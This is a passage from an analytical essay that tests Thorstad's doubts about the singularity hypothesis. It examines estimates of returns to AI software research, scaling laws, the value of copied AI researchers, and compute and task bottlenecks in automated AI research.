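If the stock of chips is fixed, *C*^*λ* is a constant, and this is Ord's general equation with *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. If *λ* is greater than *β*, *p* is above 1, and efficiency grows hyperbolically and goes to infinity at a finite date. Efficiency grows exponentially if *λ* equals *β*, and its growth rate falls if *β* is greater. Progress therefore accelerates when *r*, which is *λ*/*β*, is above 1. If nobody duplicates work, this is the same as the earlier condition that each doubling must take less than twice as much research as the one before.

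Some papers define *r* differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the whole exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 under both definitions, but the values differ. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. The exponent stays below 2 as long as *λ* is at most 1, so an estimate of 3 or 4 can only refer to the ratio.

### A worked example

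Suppose AI efficiency is tripling every year, or doubling every 7.6 months, when AI takes over the research. The table compares two cases of full automation with one in which a fixed number of people keep doing the work. In all three, *β* is 0.5.

| Who does the research | *r* | Doubling time after ten doublings | First thousandfold gain | Second thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with *λ* = 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.8 months | 4.6 years | 2.3 years |
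| AI, with *λ* = 0.4 | 0.8 | 15 months | 9.1 years | 18 years |
| A fixed number of people | – | 20 years | 56 years | about 1,800 years |

With *λ* at 0.6, efficiency goes to infinity after 9.1 years. A small change in *λ* can thus determine whether there is an explosion or a slowdown, but the two would be hard to tell apart for the first few years. After two years, efficiency would have grown about 12-fold in the explosion and 7-fold in the slowdown.

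Even a perfect estimate of *r* would not tell us when efficiency goes to infinity, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*, not only on their ratio. If *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0.83, *r* is 1.2 and efficiency goes to infinity after 5.5 years. If *λ* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.25, *r* is still 1.2, but it takes 18 years.

The times also depend on the starting pace. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expect automation to suddenly increase research labour, because the computing power needed to train an AI system can afterwards run a huge number of copies of it. They use an illustrative initial doubling time of one month. From that start, the first case in the table would reach infinity in about 14 months.

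Progress can also be fast when *r* is below 1 if it starts at a high pace. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, *r* is 0.7 and nobody duplicates work. The first doubling takes a month, the second 41 days and the third 55 days. Progress slows from the beginning, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. Evidence that *r* is a little below 1 would therefore count against a self-sustaining acceleration, but not against the kind of short burst that the weak version of the hypothesis allows.

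### Estimates from five kinds of software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the most detailed estimates, covering five kinds of software. Computer vision programs recognise images. Reinforcement learning programs learn by trial and error, and the paper measures their efficiency by how little practice they need. SAT solvers work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints. The fifth is the chess program Stockfish.

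For the first four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over a decade or two, or in one case four years. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject. The simplest estimate of *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which follows from Jones's result about steady growth. They also used a Bayesian method that allows for random variation. They started with a prior centred on an *r* of 1, with 90 percent of the probability between about 0.03 and 37, and updated it for each field using that field's average rate of improvement.

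| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Median or best estimate of *r* | 90 percent interval | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
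| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 1.6 years | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |

The chess data are much better, with 255 measurements of playing strength and a daily record of the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The researchers counted a gain of about 100 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They could then estimate *λ* at 0.39 and *β* at 0.48 separately, which gives an *r* of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. (The interval in the table follows from that error.)

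In chess, the simple ratio is above 1 and almost three times the better estimate, which is below 1. The simple method works only when effort and efficiency have both been growing steadily for a long time. If a field with a constant number of researchers kept making progress, but ever more slowly, the method would divide its growth rate by zero growth in effort and give an infinite *r*. The simple ratio is higher than the other estimate in all five fields, so relying on it makes an explosion seem more likely.

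Four of the five main estimates are above 1, but only the estimate for SAT solvers has an interval entirely above 1. SAT solvers are also a poor guide to modern AI, because they don't usually rely on deep learning. Computer vision is the closest match, and its interval includes values below 1, which would make progress slow down.

### Later estimates from the same data

Eth and Davidson put *r* at about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. They start from the result for computer vision and cite a preliminary, internal analysis by Epoch AI that suggests an *r* at least as high for large language models. For algorithms in general, they estimate an *r* of around 4, because the typical algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems while the number of American programmers and computing graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. They warn readers to be especially skeptical of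 this last figure.

They then argue that these numbers are too low because they leave out new capabilities and improvements made after an AI system's main training, such as better prompts and tools. Each omission might justify doubling *r*. Raising *r* is reasonable, but the size of the increase is a guess. If the original figures leave out some of the progress, they may also leave out some of the people who produced it, and adding those people to the research effort would bring *r* back down.

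Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use the same source in *Rebooting the Singularity* to support the strong version of the singularity hypothesis. Their growth model has an extra parameter for how quickly the number of effective researchers rises with effective compute. They set it to 1 by default, so doubling effective compute doubles the number of effective researchers. Critics dispute whether running more copies of an AI increases research labor proportionally.

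A reader who checked a draft of their paper against the source found that it gave the lower end of one interval as 0.082 instead of 0.82, and that its figure of 1.51 for linear programming did not match the median of 1.08. Kirk-Giannini replied that he had meant to use the simple ratios throughout, so 1.51 was correct but the figure for reinforcement learning should have been 1.66 instead of 1.58. The corrections slightly strengthen his case, but his choice of the simple ratios matters more. He trusts them because they depend less on a particular statistical model. Erdil and colleagues prefer the Bayesian estimates because the simple method shares their problems and has others. The chess result supports Erdil and colleagues, since chess has the best data and the simple ratio, not the Bayesian estimate, was wrong there.

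Other models rely on these estimates too. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, takes an *r* of 1.25 from the study by Erdil and his colleagues and sets *λ* at 0.4 and *β* at 0.32 to match. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both their forecast and Eth and Davidson's paper draw heavily on Epoch AI's estimates from 2024. These papers therefore don't independently confirm each other, and an error in the computer vision measurements would affect nearly all of them.

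### Why the estimates are weak

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives its own estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. These put a lot of probability on values above 1, but their ranges also include values below 1. They rely on measures of research effort and progress that the essay describes as very imperfect.

Even the rate of progress in computer vision is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates a doubling every 9 months. Eth and Davidson also cite OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to train an image recognition system halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, and that the computing power needed to run one halved every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. Together with Epoch AI's estimate, a simple ratio of 1.45 implies that the number of researchers doubled about every 13 months. If that number grew equally fast in the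 years OpenAI studied, OpenAI's figures would give an *r* between 0.8 and 0.9.

The estimates also use a different kind of efficiency from the one the model needs. In *L* = *C* × *A*, *A* must measure how efficiently AI systems run, because that determines how many automated researchers fit on the available chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates for AI use the efficiency of training, and that nobody knows how similar the returns to research are for the two.

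Training efficiency could improve much faster than running efficiency. Suppose researchers can match a model's performance with one half the size, trained on half as much data. Running the new model takes half as much compute, but training it takes only a quarter as much. If all progress were of this kind, an *r* of 1.44 for training would mean an *r* of only 0.72 for running. But Eth and Davidson expect the two kinds of efficiency to improve at roughly the same rate, because other techniques reduce only the compute needed to run a model. OpenAI's figures of 15 and 16 months support this expectation, at least for image recognition.

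Research effort is even harder to measure. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted authors whose papers dealt with both computer vision and deep learning. Their number doubled every 13 months, which is a rise of about 600-fold in ten years. Deep learning was a very small field in 2012, so such a narrow count can grow much faster than the expertise applied to the problem. If the relevant effort had doubled only every three years, *r* would be 4.

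Counting computing power as part of the effort, by contrast, lowers *r*. Researchers use computing power to run experiments, and it grew rapidly during the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the added computing power. Suppose the computing power for experiments rose fourfold every year, roughly the rate for training notable AI systems since 2010, and mattered as much to progress as the number of researchers. Total effort would then have doubled about every 8 months, and *r* would fall from 1.45 to about 0.9. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. But even if that requirement fell as fast as the computing power needed for AI labour, progress would still slow down at an *r* of 0.9.

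It isn't certain that the usual measures of effort have anything to do with progress. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data on American productivity that Bloom and his colleagues had used. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 67 years of data provided only about as much information for estimating *λ* and *β* separately as three independent years. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a *λ* of 0, which would mean that the measured number of researchers made no difference. If the measured effort did not drive progress, the data are evidence neither that automated researchers would speed it up nor that ideas were getting harder to find. The chess data did give statistically significant evidence that effort matters, though Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that people ran more tests when progress looked promising.

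All these estimates also describe progress made mostly by people, in a period when both research effort and computing power were growing. Using them to forecast an explosion assumes that *r* stays the same when AI does the research, the supply of chips is fixed, and efficiency is a thousand times higher. Eth and Davidson accept that *r* must fall to 0 as software approaches its physical limits, but see no reason to expect those limits to lie just above the first systems that can fully automate AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that economists have tested growth models only against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an explosion.

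Finally, measuring *r* may not be enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) multiplies it by two other quantities: how much AI capabilities rise when the technology improves, and how much research effort rises when capabilities do. Progress accelerates if the product of all three is above 1. The equation *L* = *C* × *A* removes the need to measure the other two by assuming that research labour is proportional to efficiency. Without that assumption, someone has to measure the link between capabilities and research effort, and the paper reports almost no evidence about its strength.

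### Feedback from the wider economy

So far the stock of chips has been fixed. In reality, better AI could increase it by earning money for its developers or by helping engineers to design and make chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes a paper from the same year in which Davidson and colleagues treat AI as one sector of a larger economy. Advances in one sector spill over into others, so some of the benefits of better AI can return to AI research by indirect routes. (Tadepalli's own model is about research that AI only partly automates.)

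Jones's equation shows why such routes could make a difference. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency eventually leads companies to increase their stock of chips by 19 percent, or a quarter of a doubling. Research labour then rises by one and a quarter doublings instead of one. With an *r* of 0.8, that is just enough to keep growth exponential, and any larger increase in chips would make it accelerate. If the stock of chips doubled every time efficiency did, *r* would only have to be above 0.5 for growth to accelerate.

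Erdil and colleagues derive a similar result for a whole economy that spends part of its growing wealth on research. If doubling the capital stock with technology held fixed raises output by *α* doublings, growth accelerates when the returns to research, *r*, plus *α* exceed 1. This matches the model in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, where returns to research of 0.32 were enough for accelerating growth if the exponent on machines was above 0.68.

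A low *r* for software is therefore weaker evidence against accelerating AI progress than against a software intelligence explosion. Feedback through the economy could keep progress accelerating over a decade without the sudden jump that software alone might produce, because chip factories take years to build. This feedback also makes a forecast harder to check, since checking it requires measuring how strongly each sector affects the others as well as the returns to AI research.

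### Do the estimates meet the burden of proof?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers hyperbolic growth in AI software plausible, calls the evidence inconclusive and recommends preparing for the possibility. That recommendation is sensible because even a modest probability can justify precautions. But Thorstad asks whether the evidence justifies substantial confidence in the singularity hypothesis, which would require stronger evidence.

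To see how far the estimates go towards meeting it, suppose that the hypothesis is true only if *r* is above 1. Erdil and his colleagues used a prior with even odds that *r* was above 1. The computer vision data raised this probability to between 75 and 95 percent, so the data favoured an *r* above 1 by a factor of between 3 and 19. The table shows what three people with different starting views should believe given that evidence, and what they should believe if someone proved that *r* is above 1.

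| Initial probability of the hypothesis | Initial probability that *r* is above 1 | Hypothesis after the computer vision data | Hypothesis if *r* is certainly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1.5–1.9% | 2% |
| 1% | 5% | 3–10% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% | 30–38% | 40% |

The 20 percent in the last row comes from a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. It is the median probability they gave to explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of intelligence. All these calculations take the data at face value. Accounting for doubts about how to measure progress and effort would bring the results closer to the initial probabilities.

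The estimates make little difference to someone who already thought *r* might well be above 1 and who doubts the hypothesis for other reasons, such as bottlenecks or physical limits. They should matter much more to someone who doubted it mainly because ideas get harder to find. Thorstad gives both kinds of reason, so he should take the estimates seriously, but they alone would not require him to give up his low credence in the hypothesis.

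Defenders of the strong version of the hypothesis have therefore not met Thorstad's burden of proof with these estimates. They have shown that accelerating progress in AI software would not be surprising if AI took over all of the research. The data give even less support to a sceptic's prediction that automated research would slow down, because chess is the only one of the five fields with a main estimate below 1, and its margin of error extends above 1.

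## Whether more computing yields proportionally more intelligence

AI software could become a thousand times as efficient without machines becoming a thousand times as intelligent. The last of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt is that intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing resources. If so, even explosive growth in computing might bring only modest growth in intelligence.

### Gains from computing in five fields

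Thorstad's main evidence comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compared computing power with performance in five fields. The paper found that computing power had grown exponentially while performance had risen roughly linearly. The table shows the gain in performance from each tenfold increase in computing power, and the share of the variation in performance explained by computing power.

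| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating of programs, 1957–2019 | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating of programs since 1990 | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in American three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F less | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
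| Oil exploration | Share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that succeeded | 43 percentage points | 85% |

Chess shows why more computing yields diminishing returns. If each player has ten possible moves per turn, a program must evaluate 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. Similarly, weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks' length, width and height takes eight times as much computation.

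The estimates for protein folding and oil are fragile. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable computing figures for only five systems. They had meant to study four oil companies but kept only BP, because the data for the others were too sparse or implausible. BP's computing power rose about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that would have added 228 points to its success rate. This is possible only because they also estimate that success with a given amount of computing fell by 14 points a year as companies used up the easier sites.

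In all five fields, software improved along with hardware, so some of the gain credited to computing power may come from better software. The returns to computing alone would then be even lower, which would strengthen Thorstad's argument.

### When a straight line is not slow progress

Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a gain of 242 points quadruples a chess program's playing strength. Strength therefore rises roughly as the 0.6 power of computing power, which is less than proportional, as Thorstad claims. But chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, so their strength grew exponentially, at about 24 percent a year.

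Three of the other scales have limits. A protein prediction can't score above 100, a company's share of successful wells can't exceed 100 percent, and a forecast's error can't fall below zero. Three-day forecasts were off by 5.8 degrees in 1972 and 3.0 degrees in 2017. If each tenfold increase in computing kept reducing the error by a third of a degree, about nine more increases would bring it to zero. On a scale with a limit, performance would have to level off even if the intelligence behind the forecasts kept growing exponentially.

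Thompson and colleagues also tried power laws, in which performance changes as a fixed power of computing. These fitted better for Go, worse for chess and oil, and about equally well for weather and protein folding. The data therefore don't establish that returns are logarithmic. The powers were tiny, though, between 0.02 and 0.11. (For chess and Go they have no clear meaning, because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary.)

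### The transistor argument

Thorstad's other argument relies on the growth in transistor counts. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase. He expects many readers to find it implausible that computers became more intelligent by the same factor.

This is a persuasive objection to strict proportionality. But he also argues that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing, it can grow exponentially only if computing grows faster than exponentially. That is true if returns are logarithmic but not if they follow a power law. The table applies four possible relationships to the growth in transistors.

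| How intelligence depends on computing | Gain, 1972–2022 | Growth over time | Computing needed for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33 million-fold | doubles every 2 years | 1,000 times |
| 0.6 power | 32,000-fold | doubles every 3.3 years | 100,000 times |
| 0.05 power | 2.4-fold | doubles every 40 years | 10^60 times |
| Logarithmic | 25 equal steps | linear | depends on the starting level |

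Growth is exponential in the first three rows, even though returns are less than proportional in two of them. The size of the power matters far more than whether it is below 1. With a power of 0.6, as for chess strength, a thousandfold gain would require a lot of computing but is conceivable. Nobody could supply the computing needed if the power were 0.05, and Thorstad's conclusion would then hold despite the mistake about exponential growth.

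### Scaling laws

The 0.05 power comes from research on scaling laws, the statistical relationships between a language model's performance and the resources used to train it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls as roughly the 0.05 power of training compute. Ord explains in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that halving the loss therefore takes 20 doublings of computing, or about a million times as much. Later research found even worse returns. Thorstad cites the scaling laws in a footnote and observes that they fall short of the proportionality Chalmers needs for exponential growth.

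But the 0.05 power would apply to intelligence only if halving a model's loss doubled its intelligence, and there is little reason to think it does. No system could bring the loss to zero, because nobody can predict every word that someone else will write. A small fall in loss can also accompany a large improvement in a model's abilities. OpenAI used about 70 times as much computing to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and about 70 times as much again to train GPT-4. By the 2020 law, each step should have lowered the loss by only about 19 percent, yet Ord describes a very perceptible leap each time.

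He concludes that AI progress has been impressive over time but not relative to the resources used. According to the Forethought essay, training compute was growing fourfold a year and better algorithms were cutting the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, so effective compute was growing 12-fold a year. At that pace, a million-fold increase takes less than six years. With a fixed stock of chips and algorithms improving at the same rate, it would take more than twelve years, unless automated research made the algorithms improve faster.

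Smooth scaling laws might also miss sudden jumps, since some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow. Thorstad accepts that this happens and that a series of jumps could in theory lead to superintelligence, but he argues that this possibility alone doesn't make the singularity hypothesis substantially probable.

### Returns to training and to longer thinking

Newer methods have diminishing returns too. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, gained accuracy on competition mathematics in roughly equal steps each time the computing used for either training or answering was multiplied by a fixed factor. Such results form a reassuring straight line on a chart with a logarithmic computing axis, although each step takes many times as much computing as the one before. Ord warns in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that such charts can be highly misleading.

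Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, finds that training language models by reinforcement learning also scales "surprisingly poorly". The training improves answers of a fixed length, but most of its benefit comes from enabling models to think productively for longer. This is a problem for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, because if a system has to think ten times as long to do better research, the same chips can run only a tenth as many copies of it.

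METR's time horizon gives a more favourable picture. Tadepalli reports that it has doubled every four to seven months. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year over the same period, the time horizon grew in proportion to effective compute raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.8. Thorstad is therefore right that returns to computing are less than proportional on this measure, as they are on chess strength, but wrong that exponential growth in computing has led at best to linear growth in performance.

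### Counting researchers instead of intelligence

The growth models behind the case for a software intelligence explosion mostly do not address whether more computing yields proportionally more intelligence, because they are based on the number of workers. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run on the same chips, even if none of them becomes more intelligent.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that if expert-level AI researchers cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. These companies now employ thousands. At the current pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would then grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

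This answers Thorstad only in part, because what Ord calls a labour explosion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is not yet an intelligence explosion. The model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) produces explosive growth in intelligence only under the further assumption that intelligence rises without limit as effective training compute rises. Even logarithmic returns would satisfy that assumption, but intelligence could then rise very slowly.

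The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. GPT-4 used about 70 times the training compute of GPT-3, and nearly three years of better algorithms, at a threefold gain each year, would bring the difference in effective compute to more than a thousandfold. If software became a thousand times as efficient and the returns stayed the same, quality would therefore improve by about as much as it did between those two models. That would be a major advance, especially if it took only a year, but it seems much smaller than the gap between a mouse and a person. To get further, the larger workforce would have to find ways of training AI with better returns. The Forethought essay suggests this may be possible, since people learn to think without reading the entire internet.

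Some forecasts combine the number of AI workers with their quality. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in effective training compute at tenfold a year and growth in the computing power for running models at 2.5-fold. It treats cognitive labour as roughly proportional to the product of the two, which gives 25-fold growth a year. The tenfold factor converts better models into an equivalent number of extra workers. If labour rose only as the 0.6 power of effective training compute, the total would grow tenfold a year, and at the 0.05 power it would grow 2.8-fold.

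### A thousand copies of one researcher

Counting workers also assumes that copies of an AI are as useful as separate researchers, which is the default in Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's model. A reader challenged this in the online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, pointing out that giving ChatGPT twice as much thinking or training time doesn't make its results twice as good. And two human researchers bring different ideas, training and backgrounds, whereas two copies of an AI are identical.

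Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies would work on different tasks in parallel, so their accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison. He imagined duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI company. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. A company that hired people instead would draw on a limited pool of talent, so later recruits would tend to be worse than Ava. He was confident that the number of effective researchers would rise nearly in proportion to the number of copies.

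The reader accepted this for a couple of copies of Ava but not for a whole company of them, which would be a "groupthink factory" with Ava's biases and blind spots in everything it did. The reader thought science advances more through collaboration and fierce disagreement than through lone geniuses. Running five instances of ChatGPT to suggest research projects wouldn't make the final ideas five times as good.

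Kirk-Giannini is more convincing about accuracy. Scaling laws describe the quality of one model's output, not how much work many copies can share, and a thousand copies could run a thousand experiments. But they might choose worse experiments than a thousand people who disagreed with one another. Retraining the copies to make them more varied would help, though it would take more computing. The example of Ava can't show how much worse the copies' choices would be.

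Suppose the number of effective researchers grows as the number of copies raised to the power *γ*. In Jones's equation, progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1/*γ*, instead of above 1, so the higher *r* is, the more loss an explosion could withstand.

| *γ* | Worth of a thousand copies, in researchers | *r* needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | above 1 |
| 0.8 | 251 | above 1.25 |
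| 0.6 | 63 | above 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 16 | above 2.5 |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At these values, progress could accelerate even if copies aren't perfect substitutes for separate people. A thousand copies would need to be worth about 38 researchers if *r* is 1.9, or about 316 if *r* is 1.2. Estimates of *r* already allow for some duplicated work among human researchers, so *γ* should fall below 1 only to the extent that copies duplicate one another's work more than people do. If the reader is right that the loss grows with the number of copies, progress might accelerate at first and slow down later.

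Even varied copies might not make up for a lack of ability. Tadepalli points out that Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. His own model separates efficiency, which supplies more automated labour, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In this model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

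His estimates suggest that the supply of AI labour is more likely to hold back progress than weak growth in capability. He puts the returns to research at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, against the usual threshold of 1. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals that extend well below 1, and an explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations. Efficiency, which affects the supply of AI labour, has the lower returns in 80 percent of them. But he infers capability from time horizons on software and research tasks, which may not capture the judgment that distinguishes Radford from a large class of students.

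## Bottlenecks in research that is only partly automated

If AI did nine tenths of the work of AI research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would become only ten times faster. Thorstad's third reason for doubt rests on this arithmetic. He gives the example of a program that takes ten hours to run. If a programmer eliminates nine of those hours, the program still takes one. Thorstad credits the argument to the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who wrote about AI and economic growth in 2019.

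Thorstad argues that one bottleneck is enough to "slow" growth, but in his summary he claims that it is enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion. The second claim is much stronger, since a bottleneck could keep research slower than it might be in an explosion while still letting it become ten times faster.

### How one slow task limits the rest

A research company can move people from its fast steps to its slow ones, which a program can't do with its effort. Suppose a project passes through ten teams of equal size, each taking a day. If AI does the work of nine teams instantly, the project takes one day instead of ten, as in Thorstad's example. The nine idle teams can then join the tenth. If ten times as many people finish the last step ten times faster, the project takes a tenth of a day, which is a hundred times faster than before.

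The gain is smaller if research needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, so that extra output from nine teams is useless without more from the tenth. AI then doesn't speed up research until the company moves people from the nine automated teams to the tenth. Even then, research speeds up at most tenfold, because the tenth team has only ten times as many people as before.

Economists distinguish these cases by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about *σ* percent more computing per employee. If *σ* is 0, the company needs its inputs in fixed proportions. If *σ* is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits output however plentiful the other becomes. If *σ* is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a lack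 of the other.

Tadepalli applies this to the tasks that make up AI research. Let *L* be the human staff and *α* the share of tasks that AI can do. If *σ* is below 1 and AI labour is unlimited, then

research capacity = *L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

The table shows this ceiling as a multiple of what the people could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | *σ* near 0 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.61 | *σ* = 0.83 |
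|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 | 760,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 | 580 billion |

Thorstad's tenfold limit is the strictest case in the middle row. The project with ten teams corresponds to a *σ* of 0.5. The last two values are the central estimate and upper limit in *GATE*, the economic model of AI automation. They come from the wider economy because nobody has measured *σ* for AI research tasks. With nine tenths of the tasks automated, the ceiling could be anywhere from ten to hundreds of thousands, so the share of automated tasks is by itself little guide to how tight the bottleneck is.

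The ceiling also rises as AI learns to do more. At a *σ* of 0.5, each halving of the work left to people quadruples the ceiling. A task that only people can do today therefore remains a bottleneck only if AI doesn't learn to do it.

### More automated tasks and more AI workers

No company has unlimited AI labour, so the next table sets AI labour at finite multiples of the human staff, with *σ* at 0.5. The entries again compare research capacity with what the human staff could do alone.

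| AI labour | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the staff | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

Each column shows what happens if AI becomes more efficient but can't do any new tasks. Research capacity levels off at the ceiling. The top row shows what happens if AI learns new tasks but its labour stays at ten times the staff's. Capacity then levels off at 11, because the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

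An explosion in Tadepalli's model therefore requires fast progress in both efficiency and capability. For each doubling of cumulative research, efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles. Efficiency returns correspond to *r* under full automation, where the threshold is 1, and capability returns must also exceed 1. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

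In this model, people's share of research work keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and an explosion can still happen if it shrinks fast enough. Aghion and his colleagues had emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth, since a fixed set of essential human tasks would eventually limit growth.

To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli pools four published figures for how fast AI is becoming more efficient. He gives half the weight to the decline in the computing a model needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. The pooled rate is about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. From these two rates he gets his figure of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

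The capability returns are harder to estimate, because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. He uses the time people needed for 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. By his estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. If *σ* is 0.61, software progress alone would raise the ceiling about 20-fold a year. He bases his figure of 3.45 on this, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

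The figure of 60 percent relies on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli fits the same curve to the 27 tasks that took more than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30 percent of the remaining work. The capability returns then fall to about 1.4. They would be about 0.5 if *σ* were also close to 0.

Tadepalli drew the inputs for his simulations from ranges like these. The capability condition held in 85 percent of the simulations, the efficiency condition in 56 percent, and both in 49 percent. He warns that this last figure is a share of simulations, not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast AI is becoming more efficient. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest and in 85 percent of the fifth where it grew fastest.

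If these estimates are roughly right, the tasks that AI can't yet do are a less likely obstacle than Thorstad's example suggests. But time horizons may not measure research judgment, and even a short task can be hard to automate if it requires that judgment. If AI never learned to do the last one in twenty research tasks, the ceiling would stay at 400 times human capacity at a *σ* of 0.5, and the acceleration would eventually end.

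Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power used to run AI workers. He leaves out the computing power that companies use to train models and run experiments, although he considers experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### Experiments on scarce chips

AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. If the number of chips is fixed, a million automated researchers might produce far more ideas than they could test.

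Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu study this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers, and treat research as a combination of labour and computing. Here *σ* measures how easily labour replaces computing, and it determines what an explosion requires:

- If *σ* is above 1, the requirement is still that *r* be above 1.
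- If *σ* is exactly 1, *r* has to be above 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight of computing in research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts computing at about two thirds of research spending, and with that weight *r* would have to be above 3.
- If *σ* is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as research advances. Since that would cause an explosion even with a constant human staff, Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible.

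They estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If labour and computing are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more computing per employee, and they did. The estimate of *σ* is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so when wages doubled relative to the price of computing, companies used about six times as much computing per employee.

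Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing became cheaper. This version estimates *σ* at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

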